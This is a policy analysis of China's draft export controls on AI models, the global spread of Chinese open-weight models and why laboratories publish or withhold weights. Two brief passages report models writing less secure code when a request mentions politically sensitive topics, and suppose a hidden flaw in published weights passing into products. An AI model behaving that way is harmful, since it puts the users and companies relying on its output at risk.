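Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register the export with MOFCOM beforehand. This requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, and it also covers exports already under way. A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. MOFCOM can add other cases. Exporters must identify themselves and the recipient, and state the destination, intended use and expected price. They have to judge for themselves whether their technology is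 on the list.

The form suits a sale better than an open release, since nobody can name the recipients of a file that anyone may download. *What Is the "China AI Ban" About?* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that lawyers who took part in consultations on the draft said companies now wanted clearer operating guidance.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

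Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 per cent over the size limit. That is enough to make it a restricted model, whatever its training compute or ranking. But Moonshot published the weights in July, before the draft appeared, so the exclusion for public technology exempts the published model from the controls, and foreigners can go on downloading it.

Moonshot's next model would be different. Suppose that it has 3 trillion parameters and that Moonshot has trained it on ordinary data but not yet released it. Nothing about this model is public, so its core technologies would be restricted from the start. What Moonshot had to do next would depend on how it wanted foreigners to use the model:

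| What Moonshot does with the new model | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API or app | No export licence |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | A licence, automatic if the risk is relatively controllable |
| Installs it on a foreign bank's servers | A licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company | A licence |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | An automatic licence |

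Moonshot might therefore find it easier to release the model publicly than to provide it to one foreign bank, even though the bank could then download it. The Diffusion rule had the same odd feature. Companies that prefer to keep their models closed cannot use the public-technology exclusion. Rong notes that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, does not qualify because Baidu has not published it.

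The controls would no longer apply to the new weights once Moonshot had posted them, because that version would then be public, so the government could stop the release only before publication. If Moonshot had trained the model on core data, however, the prohibition would apply and the company presumably couldn't get an automatic licence, since companies can apply to export restricted technology but not prohibited technology.

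The size and ranking tests will probably cover more Chinese models than the compute test, because Chinese developers are short of computing power. Many large models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each fragment of text, which reduces the compute needed to train them. The number of operations in training is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of text fragments. A model that used 60 billion parameters at a time and trained on 40 trillion fragments would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, one-seventh of the compute threshold, even if it had 3 trillion parameters in total.

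The ranking test covers strong models that are smaller. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten. It falls outside the controls only because DeepSeek has already published the weights. A relative test does not become outdated as models improve, but it is harder for a company to apply to its own work. Different benchmarks produce different rankings, and outsiders usually rank a model after its launch. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service 11 days before it posted the weights, which left time for outside testing. A company that launched the service and posted the weights on the same day would have to guess the model's rank.

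### A first step towards closure, or a formality?

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the draft as a further attempt to limit transfers of technology that matters to national security. Rong goes further and writes that Chinese AI governance has entered a phase in which technological sovereignty comes first. Considerable evidence supports Rong's view. Three months before the draft, the ministry had discussed limits on foreign downloads of weights, and the draft now groups the strongest models with technologies that need state permission for export. This permission requirement also resembles the middle tier of Chen's scheme, and the prohibition on models trained on core data resembles the top tier.

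Yuyuan Tantian rejects the idea that China is closing itself off. It stresses that the ministry explained what the draft leaves alone in more detail than what it controls. It also reports that officials consulted companies and included many of their suggestions in the published version. That is consistent with the shift from talk of limiting downloads in July to automatic licences in October. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), also state-run, cites analysts who call the changes a routine update and expect companies to keep exporting restricted technology legally.

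The best evidence for the reassuring view is that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad within a week of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a state media account. The account has an obvious reason to publicise this, but it names the companies, and both would know if the report were wrong. The releases show that the new duty did not halt open release.

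DeepSeek and MiniMax have passed through the registration system, but registration only notifies the government of an export. Their experience doesn't show how MOFCOM would decide on a future licence application for a model that alarmed it. The promise of almost immediate approval includes the qualifier "basically", and the ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops. It gives the removal of outdated technology as an example, but it could use the same power to add controls.

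For now, the draft looks much more like a formality than a ban. Chinese companies can still publish their best models, and the rules would make that easier than most other ways of sending weights abroad. But even an automatic licence would give MOFCOM written criteria for deciding which unreleased models need one, and an established procedure for applications. It could later make that procedure stricter for open-source releases without creating a new system.

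This is a national control on release, even if it does not currently block models. It turns the informal power that Webster describes into a legal one. The registration duty already gives Beijing advance notice of some releases, which Washington cannot count on getting for American open models.

Safety plays a secondary role in the licensing rules. The three general tests measure how large or advanced a model is, so a smaller model with a dangerous speciality might meet none of them. MOFCOM's spokesperson does mention keeping AI under human control and stopping malicious groups from getting dangerous technology, and the ban on malicious-code technology serves that purpose. But the ministry's published explanation does not require a developer to show that a large model is safe before its open-source release gets an automatic licence.

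Yuyuan Tantian hopes the standards will become a reference for other countries and give China more influence over international rules. It calls them transparent and non-discriminatory, in contrast to American controls that sort countries into groups, although the promise of easier exports for WAICO members also favours one group of countries. Rong, too, sees the control list as a bargaining chip in international negotiations. Neither suggests letting anyone outside China decide which Chinese models may be exported.

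The draft would still make it easier for Beijing to carry out some international agreements. If the US and China agreed to keep a certain kind of model private, MOFCOM could refuse licences to publish it.

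## What does a state gain when other countries use its models?

Before keeping a model private, either government would probably ask what it would lose, which depends on what a state gains when people abroad use its models. Officials and analysts mostly claim five gains: influence over technical standards, later sales, pressure on a rival's paid products, help from outside developers, and goodwill. Most of the evidence concerns China, whose developers lead in open models. The evidence that these models are popular is much clearer than the evidence that their popularity benefits the Chinese state.

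### How widely people use Chinese models

Estimates of the Chinese share of AI use range from 6 to 73 per cent, depending on what researchers count. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. It found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. Qwen's share of new derivatives, which are models that people make by adapting an existing one and post on the site, rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. The report's third measure came from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models.

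*U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study for the think tank RAND, looks at chatbot websites instead. It uses the analytics company Similarweb's estimates of visits from 135 countries, including China, to seven American and thirteen Chinese services. The Chinese services' share of visits was about 3 per cent before DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025. It reached 13 per cent within two months, then fell to about 6 per cent by August.

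| Measure | Source | Chinese share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative downloads, to March 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 56% | Use of copies that people have already saved |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 70% | Adapted models that companies keep private |
| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | Lambert and Brand | 73% | Closed models and other hosting services |
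| Visits to chatbot websites, August 2025 | Wang and Siler-Evans | 6% | Phone apps, APIs and downloaded models |

The figures are compatible. Chinese developers dominate among open models, but most people who use a chatbot use a closed American one.

Download counts are also a poor guide to use. Automated software tests inflate the count by fetching the same small model repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers from its own copy adds only one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Large American models can still do well against others of their size. Six months after release, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its size class had at the same age. The totals also do not show where the downloaders live, but most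 are presumably outside China, which restricts access to Hugging Face.

None of these measures shows how companies use their own copies of the models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), produced with the House Homeland Security Committee, examines three American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built the flagship model of its programming tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an outside developer recognised it.

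The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the examples are not evidence of how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees also put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41 per cent. Lambert and Brand's totals imply 62 per cent for the year to March 2026. The difference may arise because Lambert and Brand left out image generators and several other kinds of model.

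### Standards and habits

A developer who builds on a model writes software around its formats and may train small add-ons that work with no other model. Once enough developers have done this, toolmakers have to support the model, and newcomers choose it because so many others use it. Luong (2026) warns in *Two Loops* that if Chinese models became the usual starting point, China would shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems far beyond its borders.

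Qwen's share of derivatives is good evidence that it has become the usual starting point, but much weaker evidence that it will remain so. The lead has changed hands twice in little more than two years. The French company Mistral had 57 per cent of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta had 44 per cent in August 2024. By February 2026, Meta had 11 per cent and all European developers together had 4 per cent.

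Developers who use a Chinese model also do not have to use Chinese tools. Qwen models run on PyTorch, the AI software that Meta developed, and developers abroad have little need for Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's MindSpore. Luong notes, however, that DeepSeek popularised a more efficient design, the large "mixture of experts", which leading American developers now use. That brought DeepSeek prestige, but it gave China no control over the design and made its rivals' models cheaper to run.

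### Later sales of cloud services and chips

Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* compares open models to Android, the phone software that Google gave away while earning money elsewhere. On this argument, customers who start with a free Chinese model may later pay for Chinese cloud computing, chips and engineering. China has all three to sell, and Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that it is developing every layer of AI, from chips to applications.

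So far, sales are hard to find. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer. Airbnb buys computing from a provider with servers in the United States. Google kept control of the app store and services that made Android phones useful, but a developer that publishes weights keeps nothing comparable. Luong accepts that the popularity of Chinese open models has not clearly produced market share in applications such as chatbots, where much of the money is. In December 2025, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million.

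This could change. The House committees write that the "monetization phase has begun", because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But these terms apply only to the models released under them, so a customer who dislikes them can keep using an older model or try a competitor's.

### Pressure on a rival's paid products

Competition between hosts pushes the price of an open model towards the cost of running it, while the developer of a closed model must also recover its training costs from customers. According to Luong, in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of text) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though they scored the same on an independent index of ability.

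Chinese models put pressure mainly on American companies' sales to businesses. Wang and Siler-Evans estimate that about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so a cheaper rival is unlikely to attract them on price. They also found in mid-2025 that companies in each country set prices close to those of their domestic competitors, which suggests that Chinese models had not yet forced American prices down. But OpenAI did publish open weights that August, after its chief executive said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about open models.

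The best-supported gain is that American developers lose sales, which requires neither loyalty nor payment from the models' users. When DoorDash runs a free Chinese model instead of buying access to an American one, an American developer loses a sale even though no Chinese company makes one. A government in a long contest with the United States may value that loss more than the Chinese developer does. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, quotes experts who called the House inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies. Those experts assume the same price advantage that worries the House committees.

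This advantage may be expensive to maintain. The committees write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend on state investment funds and subsidised computing.

### Outside improvements and the "two loops"

Luong wrote *Two Loops* as a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes two cycles that reinforce each other.

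The digital loop begins when a laboratory publishes a model. Others adapt it and publish their versions. The laboratory's developers learn from these and build a better model, which attracts more users. By the end of 2025, Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. The site's most downloaded model late that year was a small video-captioning model that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had built from Qwen.

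In the physical loop, companies install cheap open models in factories, warehouses and robots, collect data that isn't available on the internet, and use it to improve the models. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI checks images from high-definition cameras for defects. The system reduced repair rates by 20 per cent and saves over a million renminbi (about $140,000) a year. A factory can do this with a small model adapted to its own production line, so American export controls, which mainly restrict the chips for training the largest models, do little to slow the physical loop.

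Luong makes a good case for openness within China, but that case depends little on foreign users. ByteDance built on another Chinese company's work, and the camera data came from a Chinese factory. A foreign company that adapts a model privately, as Airbnb does, sends nothing back. Foreigners who publish their improvements help American laboratories as much as Chinese ones. Luong also acknowledges obstacles to the physical loop. Chinese law restricts data sharing, and a co-founder of Z.ai has called the country's good data "fragmented and scattered".

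Some analysts also expect popular models to help China's chipmakers. A chip is worth little without software that runs well on it, so if developers adapt a popular model to Chinese chips, more customers have a reason to buy them. After R1's release, the Forrester analyst Charlie Dai predicted in TechTarget's *DeepSeek intensifies U.S.-China race for AI supremacy* that the model would spur Chinese companies to develop domestic chips. His forecast about Chinese industry does not show that foreign users will buy those chips, and they can run the same models on Nvidia's.

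### Goodwill and political content

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees open models as an increasingly important source of soft power, or influence by attraction. Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen compare the two governments' 2025 action plans in CSET's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* and find that both call for open models but differ in approach and level of detail. They argue that China hopes to gain influence by spreading its technology. To counter this, they want Washington to support American open models more strongly, adjust its export controls and give companies incentives to use permissive licences.

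Wang and Siler-Evans found that after R1 came out, Chinese models' share of visits exceeded 20 per cent in 11 countries and rose most in developing countries and those with close ties to China. But ties that predate R1 cannot be a result of it, and visit counts do not measure whether anyone came to think better of China. Chinese embassies made 401 announcements of AI cooperation between 2015 and May 2025, compared with 304 by American embassies, but Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that this affected ordinary users. They think people had avoided Chinese models mainly because the models were not good enough.

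Goodwill also requires people to know whose model they are using. Cursor's customers did not, and Airbnb's guests probably have no idea either.

The political restrictions that Chinese developers train into their models can affect people who don't know the models are Chinese. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* argues that these restrictions aren't putting users off, and notes that anyone can adjust DeepSeek's models to suit their own needs. Many users will not bother, because a chatbot that helps people change a booking is unlikely to need to discuss Taiwan. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure computer code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a reason for buyers to be careful, but it is hardly evidence that Beijing is persuading users to support it.

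### The House report and the Huawei comparison

The House committees take the danger of dependence much more seriously. They make five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance attract them, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models, and American firms also sell Chinese laboratories training data.
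- Open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent.
- The risks are growing as the models become more capable.

The committees support the finding on strategy by quoting researchers at a Chinese state academy, who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation shows that some people close to the Chinese state want other countries to depend on Chinese technology, but not whether those countries are becoming dependent.

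*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main proposals among the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models in a product for buyers. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically, penalise illicit distillation, and work with allies.

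In the foreword, the two committee chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that the equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI will be worse, because people can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products.

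The Huawei comparison fits the way the technology spreads. Companies adopted Qwen for the same reason carriers had adopted Huawei equipment, because it was cheap and good enough, and Washington noticed late. The chairmen are also right that a model can be harder to trace than a radio mast, as the Cursor case shows. If a developer hid a flaw in a model's weights, the flaw could pass into products whose owners had never heard of that model.

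But a model's developer has less control after release than a phone network's supplier has after installation. A phone network needs its supplier for spare parts, repairs and software updates, so a supplier that withdraws can gradually disable it. Published weights keep working even if the developer goes bankrupt, changes the licence or receives an order from Beijing to stop supplying Americans. Models are usually easier to replace, too. DoorDash told the committees that it would need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost at once. The committees also accept that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

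### Can a free model create dependence?

A supplier can coerce a customer only if it can take something away. The maker of an open model has given up that ability for every version it has published, so Beijing could not cut off people who have already downloaded Kimi K3. Closed models are much better suited to coercion, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

Those who worry about dependence can answer that users also need updates, tools and somewhere to run the model. A model becomes outdated if nobody improves it, so a company that has built its products around Qwen will want the next version. By then Alibaba may have changed the terms or stopped publishing weights. The company would then have to test another model and retrain its add-ons for it, although it would still have its training data. In a country with few data centres, a Chinese cloud company might be the only affordable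 host, and it could switch the service off.

Meta's experience suggests that such dependence is limited in practice. Its Llama models processed 37 per cent of the open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2025. By August, after a disappointing new version, they had dropped out of the service's monthly top ten. Most of their users there had moved to other free models, and Meta could not have stopped them. Some users stayed, and Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026, despite few new releases.

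Users could move easily because good alternatives existed, most of them Chinese. A user who leaves Alibaba for DeepSeek still depends on China for the next model. In the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, six Chinese open models placed above the best American one. China's draft export rules would let one ministry hold back all these companies' new models at once, which no single developer could do. So Beijing could gain some leverage through open models, but only over future versions, and only while nobody else publishes comparable ones. Withholding new models would also take effect slowly, since users would keep the ones they had.

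### What limits on release would cost

A limit that applied only to the largest models would barely reduce several of these gains. About three-quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and China's draft sets its size threshold at 2 trillion. Developers abroad could continue to get used to small Chinese models and build derivatives of them. A laboratory could also keep its best model private and use it to train small ones for release, much as DeepSeek used R1 to improve small Qwen models. The physical loop would continue even under a far stricter rule, because Chinese factories could obtain weights under a domestic licence.

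If developers kept their weights private, their state would probably lose less goodwill than the publicity around open weights suggests. The jump from 3 to 13 per cent after R1 was in visits to websites, and a company can offer a free website without publishing its weights. Keeping weights private might also increase sales, since customers would have to use the developer or its chosen hosts, and it would give the state more power to cut off users' access.

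A state that stopped its companies from publishing large models would mainly lose the pressure those models put on a rival's paid products. That pressure depends on large models good enough to replace the ones American companies sell. In June 2025 DeepSeek's V3 and R1, both with over 600 billion parameters, processed up to 76 per cent of the open-model text on OpenRouter. If Beijing stopped companies from publishing such models, hosts around the world could no longer compete to sell them cheaply, and American developers could charge more.

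The United States currently has less to lose than China from a limit on releasing the weights of frontier models, because its leading AI companies earn their money from closed models and its open models trail China's. It would mainly give up the chance to answer Chinese models with equally capable free ones. A limit that bound both countries would therefore suit American business better than Chinese strategy, and China would have reason to ask for something in return.

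## Is open release the strategy of the side that is behind, and would it end at the frontier?

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, while the American companies with the strongest models overall keep nearly all their weights private. One explanation is that open release suits whoever is behind. On this view, Chinese companies would stop publishing their best weights once they caught up, and each government's attitude to international limits would change as it moved ahead or fell behind.

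### When publishing pays

The business idea behind this explanation appears in a 2002 essay by Joel Spolsky, an American software developer, who argued that companies gain when the complements of their products become cheap. A complement is something customers need along with the product, such as petrol for a car. A company that sells chips or computing power therefore gains if good models are free, because people need computing power to run them. A company that sells access to a model does not have this reason to give it away.

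A company that trails a rival has further reasons to publish. For any one model, it does better by releasing the weights if

**U + P > R + K**

- **U** is the value of users it could not otherwise reach, including any improvements they contribute.
- **P** is what it gains when a free model pushes down the leader's prices.
- **R** is the revenue it loses because others can now sell the same model.
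- **K** is what it loses when competitors learn from the weights.

If a company's model is clearly second-best, few customers would pay much for it, so R is small. The leader has little to learn from it, so K is small too. Free weights may win users who would never have paid, and falling prices hurt mainly the leader. The leader has the most revenue and knowledge to lose by releasing its own weights, and customers come to it anyway. A release would also push down its own prices, which makes P negative.

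The rule applies to each model separately, so a leader loses little by publishing a weak model. OpenAI did this in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss-120b openly and, two days later, launched GPT-5 as a closed model. On the research group Epoch AI's general index of ability, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. Rank matters only through its effect on the four terms, which also depend on things such as how many chips a company has and what else it sells.

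### How far behind are open models?

The best open model is about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by counting back to the day a public closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. As Raschka notes, the laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is probably larger.

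Other estimates measure the gap in cybersecurity, which gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

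The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier model, GLM-5.2, using 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models in cybersecurity and overall.

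| Estimate | Open model | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |

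It isn't clear that open models lag further in cybersecurity than in other areas. The most recent figures suggest they do, but those figures compare different models, and CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2.

The measured gap between open and closed models may depend more on the choice of test than on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public and by eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the shorter estimates may understate the gap.

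The gap also grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. On any of these measures, the Chinese developers are still close behind. A lead of a few months is apparently enough for closed models to sell. The newsletter Interconnects argues that customers will pay for the best closed models because they keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models make the older tasks cheap.

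### Meta and Alibaba keep their best models

Meta published its Llama models for years, even when it was near the frontier. It earned its money from advertising, so it gave up almost no revenue by publishing them. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed leader when Meta released it in 2024, about as close as Kimi K3.1 Pro was on its release.

In April 2026 Meta launched a new flagship model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026). Before Meta added safeguards, Muse Spark's chemical and biological abilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold.

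This apparent retreat from open models was short. In August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer. On 15 October, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) announced an 816-billion-parameter model. A few days earlier Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks, and the open model behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Lambert thinks the open model is probably a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already launched version 1.3. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of 1.3.

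Meta now withholds the model that can compete with the leaders and publishes a weaker one. The rule implies this for a company that has begun to sell API access to its models. The open model's licence also protects some revenue by requiring any company that earns more than $20 million a month to get a separate agreement before using the model in a product. Safety could explain the April decision just as well. Commercial and safety motives are hard to tell apart because a company's strongest model is usually both the easiest to sell and the most dangerous to publish.

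Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has also presented openness as a matter of principle. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or whether it will be "a tool that empowers everyone". He may well believe this, but two months later Meta did not release the weights of Muse Wonder. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that he also defended distillation in the essay, saying that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe. A company with rivals ahead of it has more to gain from that freedom than a leader does.

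Alibaba fits a theory based on rank less well. It has published most of its Qwen family, but in September 2025 it sold Qwen3-Max only as a service. Epoch AI gives that model a score of 145, five points below GPT-5, released a month earlier, so Alibaba was well behind the frontier when it closed its flagship. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about API revenue. The managers seem to have prevailed, at least for the flagship. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, again without the weights, and claimed that the model rivalled the best American ones.

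### Zhipu and Moonshot publish theirs

Zhipu (Z.ai) moved the other way. It kept its flagship closed in 2024, but DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 changed its leaders' minds, and it has since released the weights of flagships such as GLM-5.2. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company learned from R1 that it could become famous through open models and still earn something from its API. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said in an interview that Cheung and Wang quote. He added that American customers would not accept an API from a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to release open models to reach them.

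Li's account is good evidence for the first term in the rule, the users a company could not otherwise reach. It is weaker evidence that a company's rank decides whether it releases its weights, because Zhipu was behind the American leaders both before and after it changed course. The arrival of a strong free competitor better explains the timing. Once R1 was available to everyone, Zhipu presumably could not charge as much for a closed model of similar quality, so it had less revenue to lose by publishing. Baidu, which had pursued a closed strategy, also began to release some flagship weights, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek has kept publishing its main models, so its history doesn't show what would make it close them.

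Moonshot is the hardest case for the hypothesis. The Wire China reported that within a day of its launch in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding, which is programming the parts of a website that users see. Moonshot still posted the weights 11 days after the launch. But a lead in one kind of programming is not an overall lead, and Raschka puts K3 95 days behind the closed frontier at its release.

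Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier. When Moonshot began selling access on 23 October, the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or promised weights had ever scored so well against the frontier. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had promised, giving away the second-best model on this index after selling it exclusively for 12 days.

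A company that planned to stop releasing weights at the frontier might have hesitated at that point. Moonshot may have reasoned that better closed models would soon appear, or that outside developers would not trust it again if it broke its promise. It may also expect to earn money from open weights. Lambert writes that several prominent developers now put revenue limits in their licences so they can demand a share of revenue from companies that host their models. If these licences hold up, R becomes smaller and a company can stay open for longer, though with more restrictions on its models.

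ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed even though it trails the American leaders. The rule can explain this too, since a company with hugely popular apps doesn't need free weights to find users. But nobody outside these companies knows the size of the four terms, so the rule can be made to fit almost any decision after the fact. The cases support the more modest claim that companies tend to keep models closed when they can sell them. Being ahead or already having customers makes a model easier to sell.

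### A shortage of chips could outlast the gap in quality

Chinese companies also have far less computing power than their American rivals, which gives them a separate reason to release their models openly. Running a model for customers takes chips, as training does. A company with few chips can serve only a limited number of customers, so it loses little revenue by letting others run the model, and hosts abroad supply the machines it lacks. This reasoning holds even if the company has the best model.

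DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, find that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China would then have about one-seventh as much as the United States, which is nearly three times Liang's estimate but still a severe shortage. Spending gives no sign that the shortage will end soon. The four largest American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, and their Chinese counterparts invested less than $40 billion.

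The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in model quality, so Chinese companies might match American models on benchmarks years before they have enough chips to host their own models for users worldwide. If they release open weights because their models are behind, they should start keeping new models closed once they catch up, but if they do it because they lack chips, they should continue until they have enough.

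Moonshot's recent releases fit the chip explanation better, because it published a model close to the frontier. But chips can't be the only reason companies release weights. Alibaba and ByteDance face the same American export controls and keep their best models closed, while Amazon has plenty of computing power and published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Amazon is the clearest example of Spolsky's idea, because it rents out servers on which customers can run a free model, and Ergo was too far behind the leading closed models to sell easily at their prices.

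If the chip explanation is right, American export controls may help to keep Chinese models open by limiting how many customers Chinese companies can serve themselves. If the United States sold China many more chips, Chinese developers could earn more from closed models and might release fewer open ones, but they could also train better models.

### What Beijing wants from open weights

The Chinese state does not depend on API revenue, so it weighs the four terms differently from a company. It may accept large losses at Moonshot if the models hurt American competitors or spread Chinese influence. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who calls open models a way of "using technology to carry rules". He expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards too. The state must also consider harms that a company can largely ignore, such as someone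 using a Chinese model to attack Chinese infrastructure.

Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, said on the Trivium China Podcast in July that Beijing wants competitive models, worries about their security risks, and wants to control which technology leaves the country. She thought a permanent ban on exporting open models would throw away the most momentum Chinese technology had ever had abroad. She guessed that officials would instead let companies offer a new model online at once but make them wait for a security assessment before publishing its weights. The October draft on export controls was milder because it offered automatic licences for open release.

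The security argument for openness does depend on Chinese models being behind American ones. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changed little, because few people could run the largest models at a scale that threatened China. The United States could, he said, but it already had better models. If a Chinese model were the best in the world, publishing it would give the American government, along with everyone else, an ability it didn't already have.

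Beijing could close its models for safety reasons even before they took the lead. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told the South China Morning Post (Shen, 2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that models approaching Mythos's abilities were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". In that case, the threshold for closing models would be an absolute level of ability, which a follower will also reach some months after the leader.

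China's draft rules use both kinds of threshold. One test covers any model among the world's ten most capable, which ties state control to rank for the first time. This is limited evidence for the hypothesis, because a model can be in the top ten while trailing several American ones, and a company that wants to publish it can still expect a licence. But the test would let officials act on a change of rank without writing a new rule.

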